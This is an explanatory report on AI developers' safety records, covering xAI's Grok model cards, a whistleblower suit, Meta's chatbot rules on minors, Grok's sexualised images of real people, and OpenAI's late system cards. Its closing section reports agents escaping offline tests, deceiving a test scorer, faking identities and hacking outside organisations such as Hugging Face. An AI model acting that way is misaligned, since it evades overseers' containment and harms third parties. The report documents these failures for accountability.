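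Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate was 0.67%, down from 27%, but xAI had changed the scoring. It no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a reasonable case for this, since an actor reading a script isn't lying. But without an older model's score under the new rule, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the rule change. xAI also now treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", though in 2025 it was a condition of deployment.

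Outside evidence on Grok 4.5 was less favorable than its model card. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, ranked it as one of the two easier models to jailbreak out of four leading models.

xAI published the model card for Grok 4.6 on 12 August, the day the model was released (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Five days later it corrected the results of several tests, including those for hacking requests, self-harm and lying, and listed the corrections at the front of the card. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also lists the new model's safety results next to Grok 4.5's. Compliance under standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but it rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on another set of jailbreaks, StrongREJECT. Failures on the self-harm test rose from 0.50% to 0.84%.

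Readers cannot check some of xAI's conclusions in the card. xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. The June 2026 framework has no such thresholds, and earlier versions limited only how often a model answered restricted questions, not how much it knew.

xAI also presents as a selling point something that Google tests for as a danger, the automation of AI research. It described how an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying 297 ways to make itself run faster, and how three of its proposals now serve real users. The gains were small, at 1.5% and 3.1% for two stages of the computation. Automated research is not among the four dangers in xAI's framework.

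Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the model had new safeguards and that the company claimed records for blocking malicious requests on two tests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for cybersecurity. HackerBench is xAI's internal test, so the HackerBench record carries less weight. Whether xAI published a model card for Grok 4.7 is unconfirmed.

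### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who worked on Grok's post-training, claims that people inside the company knew in 2025 that its safeguards were too weak. He sued in a California state court on 9 June 2026, days before SpaceX listed its shares. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* summarises his claim that xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks.

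According to the complaint, Kim warned the company's leaders that Grok could discriminate against people and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present AI safety findings to the leadership. He mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who has since left, rather than Musk. He accuses Ba of opposing safety measures, prioritizing rapid development and retaliating against employees who wanted stronger protections. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Kim wants damages and a declaration that xAI and SpaceX broke California's whistleblower protection laws.

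These are one side's allegations. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which is directed by Hendrycks, who defended xAI's testing in July 2025. Kim's public role in the debate gives him expertise, and perhaps also a reason to present his time at xAI as a fight over safety.

If Kim is right about the timing, xAI dismissed him within weeks of publishing its first finished framework. In it, xAI promised that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, "with protections from retaliation". The promise may not cover him, because he says he took his concerns directly to the company's leaders. California law may protect him even if the promise doesn't apply.

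Neither xAI nor SpaceX had responded publicly when Mullick wrote on 11 June. It is unconfirmed whether they have since answered the complaint or the court has made any ruling.

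## Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children

In mid-August 2025, Reuters revealed the contents of a confidential rulebook Meta had written for the people who built and trained its chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Lawyers, policy staff and engineers at Meta had approved them.

The rulebook applied to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and to the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Many of these chatbots play characters and serve as companions, and users can create their own.

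### What the rules allowed

The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's chief ethicist was among the staff who approved it, according to the Reuters report in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The table gives the main rules that Reuters described.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation; praise for a child's attractiveness | Describing sexual acts to a child in role play; describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
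| Race and other protected traits | Statements that demean people for such a trait, including an argument that one race is less intelligent | Other hate speech |
| False claims | Invented stories about real people, with a note that they are untrue | The same stories without the note |
| Professional advice | | Definitive legal, medical or financial advice |
| Images of celebrities | Answering a sexual request with a harmless picture | Nude or sexualised pictures |
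| Images of violence | Fights, threats, and adults being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

The age limit in the first row is odd, because Meta says children under 13 may not use its platforms at all. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, raised this contradiction in a letter that his office published. One example in the rulebook concerned an eight-year-old. The age limit did not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17, who may have accounts. The ban on describing sexual acts to "a child", quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, presumably still covered them.

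Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He said that Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualised children, but that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

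Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters asked about, and it did not comment on the examples about race and violence. It also declined to provide the updated rulebook, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post something offensive and a company's own product writing it. Social networks have long argued that they do not write what people post, but that argument is harder to make about a chatbot's answers.

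### Why this was not a malfunction

Meta's staff had decided in writing which chatbot answers to accept, and several departments had reviewed the decision. By contrast, when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI said that a code update had accidentally restored old instructions.

Such rules affect a chatbot through its training. Staff and contractors judge sample answers against the rules, and the developer uses their judgements to make acceptable answers more likely. If the rules class a flirtatious answer to a child as acceptable, the chatbot can give that answer while working as intended, and nobody has a reason to report a fault.

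Meta's Llama 4 model card, published in April 2025, named child safety as one of three critical areas for testing. But tests can only find violations of the standard that the testers use. If they used Meta's internal rules, a model that flirted with children could have passed.

Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept the document confidential but found this frustrating, because internal rulebooks are among the best evidence of how a company expects its system to behave. Model cards are rarely this detailed. Parents and researchers could have objected to the rules much earlier if Meta had published them.

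Meta has two possible defences. The rulebook warned that its standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers, and a company does need to define the limit of what it tolerates. Reviewers can also overlook a bad example in a document of more than 200 pages.

Neither defence is very convincing for the passages on children. Even rules that set only outer limits should forbid flirting with children. The rulebook contained a general permission, worked examples and a separate limit for children under 13, so the problem was more than a stray sentence, and somebody had thought about where to draw the line. Several departments approved the rulebook, which does not prove that every reviewer read those pages, but the purpose of the review was to check them.

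### Who wanted more engaging chatbots?

Earlier, in April 2025, the Wall Street Journal article *Meta's Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users* (Horwitz, 2025) reported that staff in several departments had worried that Meta was crossing ethical lines in its rush to make companions popular. The Journal's tests found that the chatbots would take part in sexual role play with users who said they were underage, and that some played underage characters themselves.

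Meta called the tests "manufactured" but did not deny the behaviour, according to Fortune (2025). It said it had taken extra measures against people who spend hours pushing its products into extreme uses. NDTV reported that when the Journal retested the chatbots after the changes, they still often allowed sexual fantasy with users who claimed to be minors. Meta therefore knew of the problem more than three months before it removed the passages from its rulebook.

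Both news organisations reported that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits. The Journal's sources said he wanted more humanlike and entertaining companions and did not want to miss another trend, having "missed out on Snapchat and TikTok". His push reportedly led Meta to exempt romantic role play from its ban on explicit content. According to Reuters, as quoted by Common Dreams, he scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that report.

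In January 2026, a New Mexico court made public internal Meta messages that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained for a lawsuit against the company. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes messages from early 2024, around the time Meta released the companions.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of Meta's AI companions, and asked whether the company really wanted its products "to be known for" this.

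According to one employee's message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But according to the summary of a 20 February meeting, he also wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed", with an emphasis on choice and "non-censorship". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that staff were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18. One said that safety staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

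The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", overruled its safety staff. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots.

Stone has a point, because Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages, and colleagues may have misreported his views or used his name to win an argument. But his reported position, which was to allow romance for teenagers and block explicit sex for at least the younger ones, is close to what the rulebook allowed. The reported messages do not show that he read or approved the rulebook, but they make it harder to believe that the passages on children were an accident, because Meta's senior staff had been arguing about romantic chatbots and minors since early 2024. The Journal's tests a year later showed that even the limits Zuckerberg reportedly supported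 did not work.

### Inquiries and new limits for teenagers

The first reaction came from the Senate, where Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation on 15 August 2025 by the Judiciary subcommittee he chairs. According to *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025), the investigation would examine whether Meta's products enabled the exploitation of children and whether Meta had misled the public. In his letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and version of the rulebook by 19 September, along with Meta's methods for blocking romantic exchanges with minors. He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. Markey again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether.

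Within days, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta's tool for creating chatbots, though mainly over whether chatbots were posing as mental health services. Forty-four attorneys general then wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children.

In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots. The seven included Meta, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It is unconfirmed whether the Senate, Texas or the commission has published any findings.

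Meta introduced new restrictions on teenagers' chatbot use soon after the Reuters report. In October 2025 it announced that teenagers' Instagram accounts would by default show only content that might appear in a PG-13 film, and that the same standard would apply to AI chats. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocates were sceptical. Meta also announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters, but not the Meta AI assistant. Safety staff had reportedly asked for such controls in early 2024.

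In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until it could release a new version. Whether Meta has since restored access is unconfirmed.

Removing teenagers' access does not protect adults. Robert Mahari, a Stanford researcher, made this point in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), after Reuters also reported on an adult victim. He worried that lawmakers would focus on age limits and neglect other vulnerable people, such as the lonely. Age limits also depend on knowing a user's age, which Meta often has to estimate.

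### How far did the New Mexico verdict concern chatbots?

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. The verdict was about Facebook and Instagram, not the chatbot rules, although the messages about chatbots had become public through the same lawsuit.

The case began in 2023, when undercover state investigators posed as a teenage girl (Fortune, 2026). Torrez sued that December, before Meta released the companions discussed in the messages. He accused Meta of letting adults use its social networks to find children and obtain sexual images from them. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content got past its safeguards and "did not deceive anyone" (Bloomberg Government: *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, 2026).

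The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, in breach of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. According to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of the state's First Judicial District Court, jurors estimated how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them, or who would have stayed away if it had. They settled on 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million. They did not set a separate amount for chatbots.

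The jury may still have heard something about them. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for the state, cited internal Meta tests in which chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. McCoy testified before the jury in February, but it is unconfirmed whether he presented those results then. The only chatbot testimony the judge cites dates from May, after the jury had finished its work.

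The second part of the case did briefly deal with chatbots. Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a trial without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. On 6 August he ruled that it had.

| | Jury, March 2026 | Judge, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did Meta mislead young users about the risks of its platforms? | Did those platforms harm the wider community? |
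| Payment | $375 million in penalties | $567 million for prevention, screening and treatment |
| Chatbots | No separate finding or penalty | Two restrictions on their use in New Mexico |

Four of the ruling's 201 numbered paragraphs concern chatbots. In one, Biedscheid cited testimony from an expert on child exploitation that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations. In the others, he criticised Meta for its "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as intended. He thought Meta should have expected teenagers to misuse them, since it had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evaded its safety tools.

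He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, which the company's rulebook had permitted a year earlier. Meta must also stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

Torrez called the chatbot limits one of the most important parts of the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). But the limits apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline to introduce them, PBS News (2026) reported. Biedscheid capped Meta's obligations at five years. He refused to appoint an independent child safety monitor and instead ordered Meta to report on its own compliance twice a year. Meta said it would appeal both the order and the payment. The status of the appeal is unconfirmed.

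Most of Meta's other court cases over children also concern its social networks. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing apps that harmed young people and awarded one plaintiff $6 million, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Twenty-nine states are also suing Meta in federal court over features that allegedly addict children to Instagram and Facebook, with a first trial scheduled for August 2026. A much larger New Mexico penalty of $25 billion was for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, as PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported in October.

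Torrez, whose state is separately suing over Grok, wants new laws that directly address chatbots. In August 2026 he was working with state legislators on two child safety and consumer protection bills that would cover AI and chatbots as well as social media, according to Fortune (2026).

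## Grok produced sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, X users flooded Grok with requests to undress real people in photographs. xAI had opened image editing to everyone on X that month, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly, usually beneath someone else's post. Most of the people in them were women, and some were children. Grok produced millions of sexualised images before X blocked most such requests in mid-January.

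Requests had been rising through December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms. They surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a joke picture of himself that Grok had made. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put Grok's output at 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The feature was new and already spreading, so Musk's posts may not explain the whole increase.

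### How many images were there?

The best estimates come from three analyses of images that Grok posted on X. One is the New York Times count. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published within days, reports an early sample by AI Forensics. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, gives a larger estimate.

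| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | A Google AI model, with 100 images checked by hand | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | AI-assisted classification |
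| Result | 53% showed people in minimal attire | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Estimated total | None | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |

With a random sample of 20,000 images, the sampling error on a figure of 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because of their definitions. The newspaper counted only women and chose a cautious threshold, while the Center included everyone and treated revealing clothing, including swimwear, as sexual. The Center's period was also two days longer.

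The estimates look closer as hourly rates. The Center's total averages about 11,400 images an hour and the newspaper's 8,300. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, found about 6,700 an hour over a single day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone puts the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud's sample, from a slightly earlier period, contained 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal attire, a rate less than a third of the Center's. Both methods involve guessing ages from pictures. Vergnolle calls the 23,000 a minimum and describes all of the images as child sexual abuse material, but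 the estimate doesn't support either claim. Even the lowest plausible total is in the thousands.

None of the three analyses established whether the person in each picture had consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, so some of the images may show consenting adults or people who do not exist. But Bouchaud studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. This is only indirect evidence that strangers were altering other people's photos, because the figures cover every kind of request, and at least a quarter of those were for images. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures.

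All these counts leave out images that people made privately on Grok's app and website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children.

### The choices that made it possible

People could make fake sexual images long before Grok, but they usually had to find a specialised website. One of the largest of these sites held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. xAI added a similar ability to a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

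On X, anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photo, and Grok would post the altered version as a public reply. This could humiliate the person in the photo in front of her own followers. An ordinary chatbot would have sent the picture privately to the user, who would then have had to decide whether to share it. US attorneys general wrote to xAI in January asking it to let users control whether Grok could edit their content, which implies that users lacked that control.

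xAI also allowed more sexual content than its main competitors. It had introduced a "spicy" mode for adult material on Grok's own website in August 2025. Virginia's lawsuit, described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, alleges that the published system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. It also allegedly told Grok that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

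From the start, xAI could have allowed sexual content featuring fictional adults while refusing to undress anyone in a photograph. X announced a rule close to this in January.

The filters were also weak. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked, without any need to trick Grok. Bouchaud's sample also contained Nazi and Islamic State propaganda. Six months earlier, after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI had said it was acting to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. Either xAI had not extended such checks to images or the checks did not work.

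According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, only two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. If so, xAI was very poorly prepared to release an image editor to all of X.

xAI and X had commercial reasons to be permissive. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. By June, sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report covered in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026). These incentives don't show that anyone wanted users to make illegal images.

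### What xAI changed, and what testers found

The first admissions came from Grok's own account, which posted an apology on 28 December for a sexualised image of two girls. In early January the account referred to "lapses in safeguards" that it was "urgently fixing", as quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). These posts, like Grok's other statements about itself, are weak evidence of what xAI was doing.

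On 3 January, Musk warned users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning did not change Grok. Oh's hourly count, which Bloomberg published four days later, came from the same week.

On 8 January, or 9 January in Europe, X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly. But subscribers could still make the same kind of image. AI Forensics found that verified users had accounted for 22% of image generation before the change and nearly all of it afterwards.

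The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images despite the paywall, and Futurism reported that the web version remained free. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify, which may deter some, but Virginia argues that the change merely made the abuse "profitable".

X announced on 14 January that Grok's public account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for paying or non-paying users in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X would also stop users from generating such images of real people where they were illegal, and would remove posts containing non-consensual nudity or sexual abuse of children.

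This worked much better on X. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. The share fell as well as the total, so X had probably begun filtering requests by the time of its announcement, though the smaller group of paying users may also have asked for different things. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok did not respond to most of the usual requests but still carried out some milder ones.

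The block's main gap was outside X, on Grok's app and website, where users could still generate sexual content privately. On 20 January AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals. The organisation had also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and passed suspected images of minors to French regulators.

Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's study were still public a week or more after researchers identified them, according to Oregon's Department of Justice. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, and the June report has no count comparable to January's,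 but it does show that xAI had not finished removing the images five months later.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators on three continents acted within about two weeks of the surge. Most have not announced an outcome.

| Authority | Action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Extended an order to preserve documents on 8 January; opened a formal investigation on 26 January | No decision |
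| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Outcome unconfirmed |
| France | Opened an investigation on 2 January | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Temporarily blocked Grok, by 12 January | Current access unconfirmed |
| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January; ordered xAI to stop on 16 January | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Arizona | Opened an investigation | Outcome unconfirmed |
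| Oregon and Virginia | Sued on 23 November | Cases open |
| New Mexico | Sued on 1 December | Case open |

The European case depends partly on whether Grok counts as part of X, or as a related system, under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and argues that it should have, because it had built Grok into the network. In one report, X acknowledged child sexual abuse material as a problem but rated its spread a "low risk item".

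AI Forensics pointed out that the Act did not cover Grok's separate website and apps, so X could comply while the same abuse continued there. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which committed it to identifying risks that included child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics wanted the EU's AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept this commitment. It is unconfirmed whether the office investigated.

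A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if the Commission does not enforce the ones it already had in January.

In the United States, California's Attorney General demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of the images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, more than 30 attorneys general from both parties wrote to the company. The Oklahoma Attorney General listed their demands, which included removing existing images and taking action against the users who made them.

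Ten months later, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies, accusing them of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting Grok and X as safer than they were. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon alleges Grok lacked standard protections such as adequate testing before release, filters on requests and outputs, and outside evaluation. Virginia also says X's January announcement misled the public because the app and website could still produce the images.

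Oregon says that xAI and X sent 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in January 2026, up from 116,850 in December 2025. The reports may include material that users uploaded, and a company that searches more thoroughly will report more, so these figures don't show how many images Grok made. Oregon also alleges that xAI had sent more than 135,000 reports since 2025, and that fewer than 13,500 of them initially contained enough information for investigators to use.

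SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, answered these two lawsuits in a public statement. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that the people responsible had broken its terms of service while "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had promptly tightened its protections and now screens every request before generating an image and checks every output afterwards.

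Users who asked for illegal images bear responsibility for them. But the claim that users circumvented Grok's limits does not fit the first weeks, when AI Forensics found that plain requests worked. It may fit some later cases better, since Virginia says users traded ways around those limits. Virginia faults the companies for being slow to close those gaps. Both states rely heavily on news investigations, so their lawsuits mostly repeat earlier evidence.

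Individuals are suing as well. A fourth plaintiff joined one case in August, alleging that someone had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material from her childhood photos (Chen, 2026, *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*). In September, Robins-Early reported an abuse survivor's allegation that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images (2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

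### New Mexico's case against Musk and SpaceX

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who had won the case against Meta earlier in the year, filed an 83-page complaint in Santa Fe. The defendants are Musk, xAI, X, X's payments company, SpaceX and SpaceX's AI subsidiary (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*).

New Mexico alleges that Grok made "dozens" of sexualised images of the state's residents without their consent. Some of the images depicted "real children living in the State", according to the complaint quoted in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (Vikram Singh, 2026).

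The most serious new allegation is that xAI knew Grok tended to make such material, even when nobody had asked for it. According to Faisal's summary of the complaint, xAI and Musk received many warnings about this from staff, testers and users, which managers dismissed or ignored. If the state can prove this, xAI could not plausibly describe the episode as unexpected misuse. But Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the attorney general's press release does not date the warnings. A warning from before the December release would be far more damaging than one from the middle of the scandal. Devin Kim, the former engineer suing xAI, also says the company ignored his concerns, but the reported ones were about discrimination and weapons.

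New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act, the surrender of profits and a court order against the alleged practices. The total penalty may not be small, despite the word "dozens". In the Meta case, the jury counted 75,000 violations of the same law.

In January, according to Bot Mutiny, Musk said he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." This denial covers only nudity and his own knowledge, whereas the researchers counted sexualised images more broadly. Neither he nor the companies appear to have responded to New Mexico's suit by 3 December.

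All three states named SpaceX in their lawsuits, although it bought xAI on 2 February, after the surge in images and X's main restrictions. No court has ruled on whether SpaceX is liable. Under American law, owning a subsidiary does not normally make a parent company liable for the subsidiary's conduct. The states would usually have to show that SpaceX took part in the conduct, took on the liability in the purchase, or ran xAI as an extension of itself.

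The states have a more direct argument about the months since February. If the safeguards remained inadequate or the public assurances misleading, that happened while SpaceX owned the business. Oregon also cites SpaceX's investor filings, which reported a combined 550 million monthly users for Grok and X, to show how far the images could spread. Even if the courts dismiss the claims against SpaceX, a large penalty against xAI would cost SpaceX's shareholders money.

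SpaceX did not own xAI when xAI opened image editing to everyone on X, so its later ownership does not make it a cause of the original failure. States still have reason to name SpaceX, because a parent company can pay penalties and order changes. X was more directly involved, since it already belonged to the same group as xAI and supplied both the public replies and the audience. Musk controlled all three companies throughout, so a court could hold him responsible without finding that SpaceX's ownership made any difference.

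## How the three compare with other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known independent developers. Their main business is their own models, although Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon hold shares in Anthropic. Both have also had safety lapses. OpenAI has published safety documents late or not at all, Anthropic has withdrawn its best-known safety promise, and agents from both companies have hacked outside organisations during tests.

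Most outside reviewers still rate the two above Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But several smaller independent developers score worse than the three, so independent developers do not always get better ratings.

### OpenAI's late and missing system cards

On 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish a separate card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". A month later the company put some of the model's safety results on a new web page.

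OpenAI had also published system cards late before. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the card on 8 August. It launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February.

| Product | Developer | Time from release to first card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 87 days |
| Deep research | OpenAI | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 22 days |
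| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No card |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42 days |

OpenAI's longest delay was about twice xAI's and four times Google's, though there were some mitigating circumstances. OpenAI released GPT-4o eight days before the Seoul commitments, and its launch announcement said the model had scored no higher than "medium" for any of the severe dangers OpenAI tracked. Deep research was at first available only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and OpenAI published the card the day it opened the product to cheaper plans. Google, by contrast, had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users before publishing anything.

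OpenAI said it did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier. That is a better reason than Google's "experimental" label, because the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released a more capable model, o3, and published its card the same day. But OpenAI alone decided that GPT-4.1 fell below the frontier, and developers who built products on the model never got the card they needed to check that decision.

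Anthropic, an independent developer, has a better record of publishing system cards on time. For example, it published a long system card for Claude Opus 4 on the day it released the model in May 2025.

### Agents that attacked outside organisations

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills that was supposed to run offline, and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

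In early August, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests, and on the same day UK AISI described an agent that had faked identities to plant malware, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. UK AISI's evaluation covered agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that the institute found both kinds of agent taking unauthorised actions online. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, Fortune reported.

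*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Hendrycks advises xAI, but Anthropic has itself admitted to such incidents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did much the same thing during a cybersecurity test that summer. Such accidents have happened at both integrated and independent developers, and nothing in the published accounts links them to who owns the company.

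The number of published cases is a poor measure of which company is most careless. A developer that watches its agents closely and reports what it finds will have a longer list than one that does neither. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 19 cases, though the victim of the most serious one disclosed it first.

OpenAI faces accusations like those against Meta over chatbots and young people. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing the company over ChatGPT's conversations with him and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time.

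### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

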